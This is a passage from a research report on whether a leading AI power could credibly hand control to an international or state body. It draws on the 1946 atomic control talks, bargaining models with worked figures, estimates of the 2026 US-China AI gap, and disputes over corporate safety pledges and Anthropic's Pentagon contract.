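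Powell's condition also suggests that the deal was fragile. If neither side expected an arms race to do it much harm, both would have seen little to gain from avoiding one, and even a modest shift in power could have ruined the deal.

By mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the talks and was continuing them for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Soviet leaders also wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb program. Propaganda explains the speeches and the fight over the veto better than it explains the failure, since both governments may have turned to it because they no longer expected a deal.

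Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, along with the discovery of Soviet spies, made each side less willing to rely on the other's word. In the example above, where each side thinks the other has a 60% chance of keeping its promise, these events would lower that estimate. Acheson had warned that an unrelated crisis could wreck the plan halfway through, which was one of his reasons for keeping the American advantage until late in the process. Mistrust and the commitment problem are therefore hard to separate in this case.

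Secrecy is probably the strongest rival explanation, because it kept the two sides from agreeing on how strong each was. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and it tested one in August 1949. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to process poor ore quickly. American officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to compromise, nor did Soviet leaders, who knew more about their own progress, have much reason to accept the terms on offer. Secrecy also misled American military planners about their own arsenal. One plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven.

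Better information might have led to more realistic offers, but the sides would have had to reveal it first. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. For example, inspectors who could prove that there was no secret bomb plant in the Urals would also have learned where the real plants were.

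The talks give the commitment explanation some support. Delegates made progress on questions that did not affect the balance of power. In September 1946 the Commission's scientists, including the Soviet member, unanimously found no technical reason why control could not work. In December, Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies could take some decisions by majority vote. The two sides made no progress on when the United States would give up its bombs, and in 1947 they could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. But they also stayed far apart on international management of atomic plants, which the Soviet Union opposed partly for ideological reasons.

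Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, much greater fear of an arms race, or two countries with equal nuclear and conventional forces. The last fits the commitment explanation best, because equal powers could have disarmed at the same pace and neither would have had to go first. The case shows that a commitment problem can be serious even when the leader itself proposes the handoff, but it does not show that solving the problem would have been enough for the plan to succeed.

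### Where AI differs

In 1946 the American monopoly on nuclear weapons was certain to end, and the Soviet Union, as the laggard, could wait until it had its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A laggard in AI may therefore fall further behind while it negotiates, which gives it more reason than Stalin had to accept a deal early and gives the leader less reason to offer one.

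The ability to copy AI weights would make the hidden veto stronger. A bomb or a reactor is in one place, and inspectors can measure how much uranium has gone through a plant. An AI leader could keep a secret copy of its weights, so the laggard would have to worry about betrayal even after the last stage. The leader would also have less protection than the United States had in 1946. The consultants counted on other countries being unable to learn quickly how to build and run the plants, even if they knew the theory. Much of an AI developer's know-how goes into the weights, and whoever receives a working copy can use it without repeating the work.

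The 1946 plan also relied on bombs being slow to build. If a government had seized an atomic plant, other countries would have had months to respond before that government had many bombs. A government that seized a data center containing a finished model might be able to use the model the same day. A transition lasting several years could also be too slow for AI, because the models the leader agreed to hand over in the first year might be obsolete by the third.

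Separating dangerous uses from harmless ones would also be harder with AI. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would run power stations but be very hard to use in bombs. Other scientists criticized the idea almost immediately, and it never worked. But only a few places in the world were doing atomic work in 1946, so an international authority could have taken them over without much effect on the rest of the economy. Many industries already use AI, often on the same chips that could train a dangerous model.

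Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was more open and international than atomic technology had been. This is less true of the most advanced models now, since leading companies keep the weights and many of their training methods secret. Private ownership remains a large difference. The US government owned the bombs and the plants that made their fuel, so Truman could offer them to an international authority. To make a similar offer with AI, a president would first have to obtain the models from the companies that built them or persuade those companies to take part.

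## What happens when the sides disagree about how decisive the lead is?

In 1946, secrecy kept the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on how strong each was. A leader and a laggard in AI could similarly misjudge each other, and their disagreement could prevent a handoff even if everyone trusted the receiving body to keep its promises.

Suppose a contest would again destroy 20% of the value at stake. The leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9, so it expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a contest and will accept no less. The laggard puts the leader's chance at 0.6, so it expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for itself and will concede at most 0.68. Because of this mutual optimism, as political scientists call it, no division gives both sides what they expect from a contest.

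| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Laggard's estimate of the leader's chance | Least the leader will accept | Most the laggard will concede | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | No range |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

If the two sides swap beliefs, the bargaining range is more than twice as wide as when they agree. A laggard that overrates the leader makes a generous offer, and a leader that underrates itself readily accepts it. Disagreement therefore blocks a bargain only when each side rates its own chances higher than its opponent does.

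The deal fails when the two estimates differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the value that a contest would destroy. With *d* at 20%, the limit is 0.25. The estimates in the top row differ by 0.30, so that deal fails. If both sides thought a contest would destroy half the value or more, they could disagree completely about who would win and still find a deal. The same formula gave the largest sudden loss of power that a very patient actor could accept.

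In Slantchev's model of mutual optimism, the sides are unsure which of two situations they are in. In the case of AI, the leader's advantage might be decisive, making it certain to win a contest, or it might mean little, leaving the odds even. A leader that thinks a decisive advantage 80% likely puts its overall chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. A laggard that thinks it 20% likely puts the leader's chance at 0.6. If even a decisive advantage gave the leader only a 0.9 chance of winning, the two estimates would be 0.82 and 0.58, and a deal would just be possible. Slantchev therefore expects an untested technology that might prove decisive to make war more likely. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI is such a technology.

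### Could AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

The case for a decisive advantage relies mainly on how fast AI could improve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". In those months the leader might advance from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it. He thinks the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect a state with a monopoly on such AI to be able to reshape world affairs on its own terms.

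*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes how, once automated research had turned a small lead into a large one, a developer could interfere with its rivals' AI development and build up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Some experts find a rapid acceleration plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

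Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive lead. To get its way in everything, a state would have to limit the damage from its nuclear-armed rivals' retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and Patell and Guest note that this depends on many demanding technical conditions. They cite unpublished work by Coates, who concludes that having the only powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive strategic advantage.

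In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a rival's ability to strike back. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defenses good enough to stop any missiles that survived.

Submarines make it very hard to destroy a rival's whole nuclear arsenal at once. Radar is of little use underwater, the oceans are vast, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters that the rival patrols. Winter-Levy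 points out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of sinking each one, at least one survives about 10% of the time.

The attacker would also need to trust its own technology. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

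These arguments are weaker if technology advances too fast for the defender to respond. For parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, so submarines can be vulnerable for a time. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Navies would then face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the new American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her view of deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, already takes the possibility of a disarming strike seriously if one side has a large AI lead.

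The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that once AI methods are invented, building products and getting people to use them will take decades, because organizations and laws change slowly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues much the same about armed forces, comparing them to someone with a feast on the table whose jaw is wired shut.

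Slow adoption would do little to stop an intelligence explosion, because it could take place inside one company. But to disarm a nuclear power, the leader would also have to manufacture sensors and weapons, place them around the world and train people to rely on them. A lead of less than a year seems too short for this unless AI speeds up manufacturing and military planning as much as it speeds up research. A longer lead is harder to judge, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. Rendall and colleagues relay a comparison from those who think the lead could be decisive, that people speculating about such inventions may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

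Some of the disagreement is about what the lead could win. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. A lead in AI might likewise fail to force China to give up territory. It could still win the leader most of the revenue from AI and most of the votes in a receiving body, contests in which nuclear threats are of little use. A leader negotiating a handoff could therefore put its chances at 0.9 without believing that it could disarm anyone.

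### How large is the lead in late 2026?

The gap between American and Chinese models appeared to be closing between June and October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese models, but Bloomberg's earlier figures showed the same trend.

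By December the gap looked much larger. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), 祁 (2026) reported scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% below the top score.

A change in the tests explains part of the difference. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private questions to its tests. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the old version and was twelfth in December. 祁, who runs an AI business, thinks the new tests revealed a gap that the older ones didn't show.

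The measured lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, also depends on the test. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. An actor that gives up control in a handoff could still download an open-weight model, so the gap roughly measures how much worse off it would be.

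Forecasts vary too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

A leader could cite the published December scores and a laggard the published October figure. Even if they agreed on the number, they might disagree about what it meant. A nine-month lead could be decisive on Aschenbrenner's account, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's it would end long before most organizations had changed how they work.

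### Why outsiders cannot see the lead

Public rankings cover only the models that developers let others test. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. A laggard that tests everything on the market is therefore measuring what the leader had some months ago. If AI does more and more of the research, the models that most affect the size of the lead may be the ones that only the company's staff can use.

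Chips are easier to count than improvements in algorithms are to detect. Governments can follow shipments and look at satellite pictures of data centers, but that tells them little about how well a company uses its hardware. A training method that needs half as much computing power has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and it may exist only in a few files and the minds of a few researchers. 祁 credits better algorithms and model designs for much of China's progress over the previous two years, when its developers had far less computing power than their American rivals. An observer who counted only chips would have underestimated those developers.

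Even people who test a released model can misjudge what it can do. Modern models can work on a problem for longer before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that are impossible at a low setting become possible with enough computing power. A laggard with few chips might test a model at a low setting and miss what its owner can do by using a thousand times more computing power on each question. Secret cyberattacks are another source of error. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems.

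The people who would have to approve a handoff are also uncertain. The retired American general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". An official who believes the second claim will see no reason to make a serious offer to a company or a foreign rival. Pruet and colleagues want AI companies to give governments better technical information, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War. But their employer is one of those companies and would choose what to share.

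### Why conflict may require uncertainty

Powell's theory concerns sides that know how power will shift. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that preventive wars rarely come about this way. Economic growth can change the balance of power, but most large and rapid shifts result from a state's decision to invest in military strength. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. The state then has no reason to invest, so power does not shift and there is no war.

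Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that Japan and West Germany grew quickly in economic terms but decided not to build nuclear weapons, and that the United States never saw them as military threats. A nuclear program takes years to produce a weapon, so rivals who know about it have time to act. War therefore requires some uncertainty about whether a shift in power is coming. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over a nuclear program that did not exist.

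In an invented AI example, both sides agree that the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a contest, and they split each year's benefit in the middle of the bargaining range, with 0.58 going to the leader and 0.42 to the laggard. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, this split is worth 5.8 to the leader and 4.2 to the laggard. The leader can start a project that would make it certain to win from next year on.

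If the laggard sees the project, it will fight at once, because a contest is worth 3.2 to it and waiting at most 2.8. The contest would leave the leader with 4.8, less than it already has, so the leader does not start the project. If the leader could keep the project secret, it could demand about 0.90 a year afterwards, and the total would be worth 8.7. Even if the project cost nothing, a 75% chance of discovery would deter the leader, but a 70% chance would not.

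The laggard knows this. If it waits and the project is real, it ends up with only 1.3, so it should attack once it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that the leader has such a project. It could therefore attack a leader that had started nothing, on suspicion alone.

AI investment partly fits this theory. Data centers are large and take a long time to build, so rivals can spot them before they are finished, but a better algorithm can arrive suddenly and in secret, which is the kind of investment that Debs and Monteiro consider dangerous. Data centers also serve ordinary customers, so a rival that sees one may still not know whether the company is using it to train a chatbot or a system that could automate AI research.

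Deterring the investment may also be impossible. Companies build data centers to make money, and their government may never have decided to seek a military advantage, so there may be no single decision for a rival to influence. The threat must be believable too, and several RAND researchers doubt that either the United States or China would start a war over the other's AI. If they are right, the leader could build openly and power would still shift, so Powell's original problem would return even without secrecy.

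Other work suggests that uncertainty can sometimes keep the peace. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states don't know how power will shift and have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in standard models, which assume that states know how power will shift. Debs and Monteiro describe a different case, in which a state knows about its own investment and hides it. A laggard in AI faces both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody, including the leader, knows how powerful the next generation of models will be, but the leader usually finds out much sooner.

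### Would it help to disclose the lead?

Mutual optimism would disappear if both sides had the same accurate information. In the opening example, a laggard that accepted the leader's estimate of 0.9 would concede up to 0.92, and both sides would accept any share for the leader between 0.72 and 0.92. If the evidence showed that the true figure was 0.6, the leader would lower its demand to 0.48.

Disclosure can also create a commitment problem where there was none. Suppose the laggard has a 0.4 chance of winning a contest now and expects a 0.3 chance next year. A contest now is worth 3.2 to it, and waiting could be worth as much as 5.0, so it waits. The leader then proves that its next model will make the leader certain to win. Waiting is now worth at most 2.8 to the laggard, so it has reason to attack now. If the leader had instead shown that progress was slowing, the laggard would have been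 even more willing to wait.

A leader that expects to gain a large advantage may therefore prefer to say nothing until the advantage is ready to use. It can then reveal everything safely, because the laggard can do little in response.

Revealing a strength may also destroy it. Slantchev gives the example of the Korean War in 1950, when American leaders looked for signs that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. They saw no troop movements and no preparations in Beijing, so they sent the troops in. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into position, marching only at night. If the Americans had known, they would probably have stayed out. But China could not be sure of that, and American aircraft might have destroyed its army if China had revealed it.

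An AI leader that wanted to prove its skill at hacking would have the same difficulty. The most convincing proof would be to reveal an unknown flaw in the laggard's systems, which the laggard would then repair. If the leader demonstrated a new kind of model, its rivals would learn that the approach works, which can save them years of trying others.

Rivals have little reason to believe what each side says about its own strength, because such claims are easy to make whether or not they are true. A weak laggard has reason to sound strong in a negotiation, but it may also want to look weak, for example to avoid tighter export controls. A leader has reason to sound strong to investors and negotiators, but to sound weak if it fears sabotage by a rival or a takeover by its own government. These audiences all read the same news, so when a company tells investors that superintelligence is two years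 away, foreign governments hear it too and have to guess whether the claim is a warning or a sales pitch.

In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether more openness would make an AI race safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and she suggests a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to defeating its nuclear deterrent. Competition also gives both sides reasons to keep secrets, so a race may be unlikely to become both faster and more transparent.

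Formal inspections would have to cover a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the same volume, civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. An outside organization that both sides trusted could avoid some of this intrusion by running private tests on the leader's unreleased models and publishing only the scores, which would show roughly how large the lead was without revealing how the models work.

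Such tests would be most useful if the lead turned out to be small, because the leader would have to moderate its demands and the laggard could safely wait. But a leader with a small lead might refuse to take part, since the scores would weaken its position. A leader with a large lead might also refuse, for fear of alarming its rivals. The laggard would then have to guess whether the lead was small or large, and the more it suspected a large one, the less willing it would be to wait.

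## Why might the people who run a leading AI project block a handoff their state would accept?

This report has so far treated the leader as a single actor. In reality, a few executives or officials would have to approve a handoff, and some of them could lose their positions as a result. They might therefore refuse a deal that would leave their country better off.

### Powell's model of two factions

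Powell describes this possibility in a separate model, where two factions compete for control of one state. The ruling faction decides whether the state fights a rival state or accepts a deal. It also divides what the state ends up with, but must leave the other faction a share λ, less than half, to prevent a coup or civil war.

The ruling faction stays in power with probability *r* if it accepts the deal, and with probability *r*′ if it fights and the state wins. If the state loses, both factions get nothing. A deal that gives the state a share *x* is worth *x*[*r*(1 − λ) + (1 − *r*)λ] to the ruling faction. As before, *p* is the state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that fighting destroys, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*)[*r*′(1 − λ) + (1 − *r*′)λ]. The rival state will concede at most *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. No deal can satisfy both the rival and the ruling faction if

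*d*[*r*(1 − λ) + (1 − *r*)λ] < *p*(1 − *d*)(*r*′ − *r*)(1 − 2λ).

The left side is always positive, so a deal can fail in this way only if fighting improves the ruling faction's chance of staying in power. It is more likely to fail when the state would probably win, when fighting would do little damage, and when being in power is worth a lot.

In AI, the ruling faction could be the managers of the leading project, and the other faction could be the people who would replace them. In the earlier example, the leader had a 0.7 chance of winning a contest that would destroy 20% of the value. It could expect 0.56 from the contest, and its rival would concede up to 0.76. Suppose the faction that is not in charge gets 10% of the leader's share, and the current managers have a 90% chance of staying in charge if they refuse the handoff and win.

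| Managers' chance of staying in charge after a handoff | Part of the leader's share they can expect | Smallest share for the leader they would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.56 | Yes |
| 80% | 74% | 0.62 | Yes |
| 70% | 66% | 0.70 | Yes |
| 60% | 58% | 0.79 | No |
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 | No |

A handoff that gave the leader 0.66 would be 0.10 better for it than a contest. But if the managers had only a 50% chance of staying in charge, they could expect 0.33 from the handoff and 0.46 from the contest, so they would refuse, preferring what Powell calls "the larger share of the smaller pie". With these figures, a deal is possible only if the managers have at least a 63% chance of keeping their positions.

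The managers' replacements could expect 0.33 from the handoff instead of 0.10. They could give the old managers 0.15 and everyone would still gain. But once in charge, the replacements would have no reason to do so, which makes this a commitment problem within the leader's own side.

More powerful AI could make this problem worse. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. In Powell's terms, λ would be very small, so losing control of the project would mean losing nearly everything.

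### Rulers who expected punishment

Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, model how rulers behave when a peace deal threatens their own future. In the model, a ruler concedes more if the outcome has little effect on whether they stay in office and if losing office has mild consequences. Their tests supported the model's predictions about which kinds of dictatorship get involved in wars. The model also offers an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. A democratic leader's hold on office depends less on how a war ends, and leaders who lose elections usually keep their freedom and property.

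Goemans had earlier found that the risk of losing office could not by itself explain why governments fought the First World War for four years. Germany's rulers feared that even a modest defeat would bring a revolution, so they had little to gain from a compromise peace and kept gambling on victory. The Bolsheviks shot Russia's former tsar and his family in July 1918, and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands that November.

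The political scientist Prorok found a similar pattern in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Government and rebel leaders who were responsible for the war were more likely to be punished if it went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars more often had extreme outcomes. If this carries over to AI, a new chief executive who had no part in a company's earlier decisions might accept a handoff that its founder would refuse.

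An American executive has much less to fear than a dictator, so this research suggests that resistance to a handoff would be fairly weak in the United States. The risk may be greater in China. Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticized financial regulators in October 2020, and the authorities stopped his payments company from listing its shares.

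### How long do exit guarantees last?

Countries have often tried to make it safe for rulers and soldiers to step down, usually with an amnesty or reserved seats in parliament.

| Guarantee | Granted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Spain: amnesty covering the Franco dictatorship | 1977 | Remains in force |
| Brazil: amnesty covering the military government | 1979 | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2010 |
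| Chile: Senate seats for former military commanders | 1980 | A constitutional reform abolished them in 2005 |
| Zimbabwe: seats in parliament for whites | 1980 | Parliament abolished them in 1987 |
| Argentina: laws stopping trials of officers | 1986–87 | Congress annulled them in 2003 |
| Uruguay: law stopping trials of officers | 1986 | Parliament overrode it in 2011 |
| El Salvador: amnesty for civil war crimes | 1993 | The Supreme Court struck it down in 2016 |
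| Liberia: asylum in Nigeria for President Charles Taylor | 2003 | Nigeria gave him up in 2006 |

Six of these eight guarantees failed, after 3 to 25 years. The cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so less famous guarantees may have lasted better. Argentina fits the theory closely. Its Congress passed the second of the two laws soon after an army mutiny in 1987, and annulled both once the army was too weak to threaten anyone.

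A guarantee against prosecution can be useful even if it doesn't last forever. Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet was 82 when he took a Senate seat for life in 1998, which gave him immunity. British police arrested him that October, and Chilean courts later removed his immunity, but he died in 2006 without being convicted. Many AI executives are in their forties, so they would need protection that lasts much longer.

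### What executives, officials and owners could lose

Money is the easiest of their losses to replace. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at its first closing price, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the government takes the company over, a court can use the market price as a starting point for compensation. But an executive who expects the shares to be worth five times as much in a few years would see payment at today's price as a loss. The listing also adds many new owners who could object to a handoff on poor terms. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits.

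Status is harder to replace. The head of a leading AI company has access to heads of state and a say in what may be the most important technology of the century. Officials who run a government project could lose their budgets, staff and access to secrets if it passed to an international body, and they own no shares that anyone could buy.

A handoff could also expose executives to legal trouble, because new managers would have the company's internal records. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating both companies and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Executives who keep control cannot escape such an inquiry, since the agency can demand the documents anyway, but they can choose the lawyers and decide how the company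 responds.

Some managers may sincerely believe that AI is safest in their own hands, an attitude related to the "saviour premium" that Tan describes. This belief can block a deal that would otherwise work. In the first table, managers with an 80% chance of staying in charge would accept 0.62 for the leader. If they thought the receiving body would waste a fifth of the value through bad decisions, they would demand 0.78, which is more than the rival would concede. Officials who trusted the receiving body would consider the same offer good. It may be impossible to tell whether such managers are protecting the public or their jobs, and the managers may not know either.

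### What happened to two promises of restraint

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI kept a lot of discretion. It would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and it would settle the details case by case. The promise to give up the race also applied only if someone else was ahead, so it would never have required OpenAI to give up a lead.

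OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, do not mention stepping aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). In them, OpenAI acknowledges that it is now "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about when and how its principles could change. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the charter's promise to step aside.

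Anthropic's commitment was more precise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause and that a board member had argued for more flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead."

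Anthropic (2026) described the new version as an effort to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its list of changes.

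A promise to pause differs from a promise to hand over control, and Anthropic revised its policy openly instead of secretly ignoring it. But the pledge was easy to make in 2023, when the higher capability levels were still far off, and became harder to keep as they got closer. A promise to hand over control would probably also become harder to keep, since the lead it covers would become more valuable every year. The company objected to acting alone, so it might have kept a pledge that also bound its competitors. OpenAI's charter had no such protection, because any other rivals could have kept racing while OpenAI helped the leading project.

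### Governments that rewrite their deals

Managers willing to hand over control to their own government still have to wonder whether it will keep its side of the deal, because it makes the laws that are supposed to bind it. In 1672, for example, King Charles II of England stopped repaying many of the bankers who had lent him money.

The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over taxes and spending, and judges became more independent of the king, so the Crown could no longer change the terms of its debts by itself. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by 1739. Other economic historians point out that interest rates remained high for decades after 1688. Lenders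 may have wanted to see the new institutions work before they trusted them, and AI companies might not have decades to wait.

Foreign mining and oil companies face a similar problem, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain. A government offers good terms to attract an investor. Once the investor has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand better terms for itself. In 1967 Chile bought 51% of the El Teniente copper mine from the American company Kennecott. Four years later, a new government nationalized the whole mine. It deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation and concluded that it owed Kennecott nothing.

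An AI model becomes outdated much faster than a mine, so a government that took over an AI company would have more reason to treat its researchers well while it still needed them. But a company that expects a takeover on bad terms may spend less beforehand on work that would mainly benefit the next owner, such as long-term safety research. This is an example of the hold-up problem Powell mentions from economics, in which people invest too little because someone else may later decide how to divide the gains.

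### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over terms of use that the government had previously accepted. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

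In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published its new safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

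Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A company that had handed over its weights would be in a similar position, but would have no other customers to rely on.

The courts have given Anthropic partial protection. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She had already temporarily blocked the measures, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But in September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions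 and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Even a complete victory would not restore the earlier relationship. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and MeriTalk reported that by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other systems.

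The government's defenders think its demands were reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on can restrict lawful uses of its technology. The Pentagon was also proposing terms for a new deployment, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier, so the government did not simply break its word. The dispute is more worrying as an example of how far the government would go to punish a company that wanted to keep the old terms.

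OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that the company accepted "all lawful purposes" but put references to existing laws and Pentagon policies into the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said this would protect the company's limits if the law later changed. Oil and mining companies use similar stabilization clauses to freeze a host country's laws as of signing. The lawyer Charles Bullock thought the contract seemed to bind the Pentagon to current surveillance law, but he pointed out that the Pentagon could change its own policies on autonomous weapons at any time.

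OpenAI also planned to build technical limits into its systems, including software that would refuse prohibited requests. These limits would protect the company more than a contract alone, but only while OpenAI ran the software. A few days later, Altman said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that the two sides were adding to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). The Pentagon was willing to reopen the terms in OpenAI's favor just after losing another supplier.

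### Can the state overrule them?

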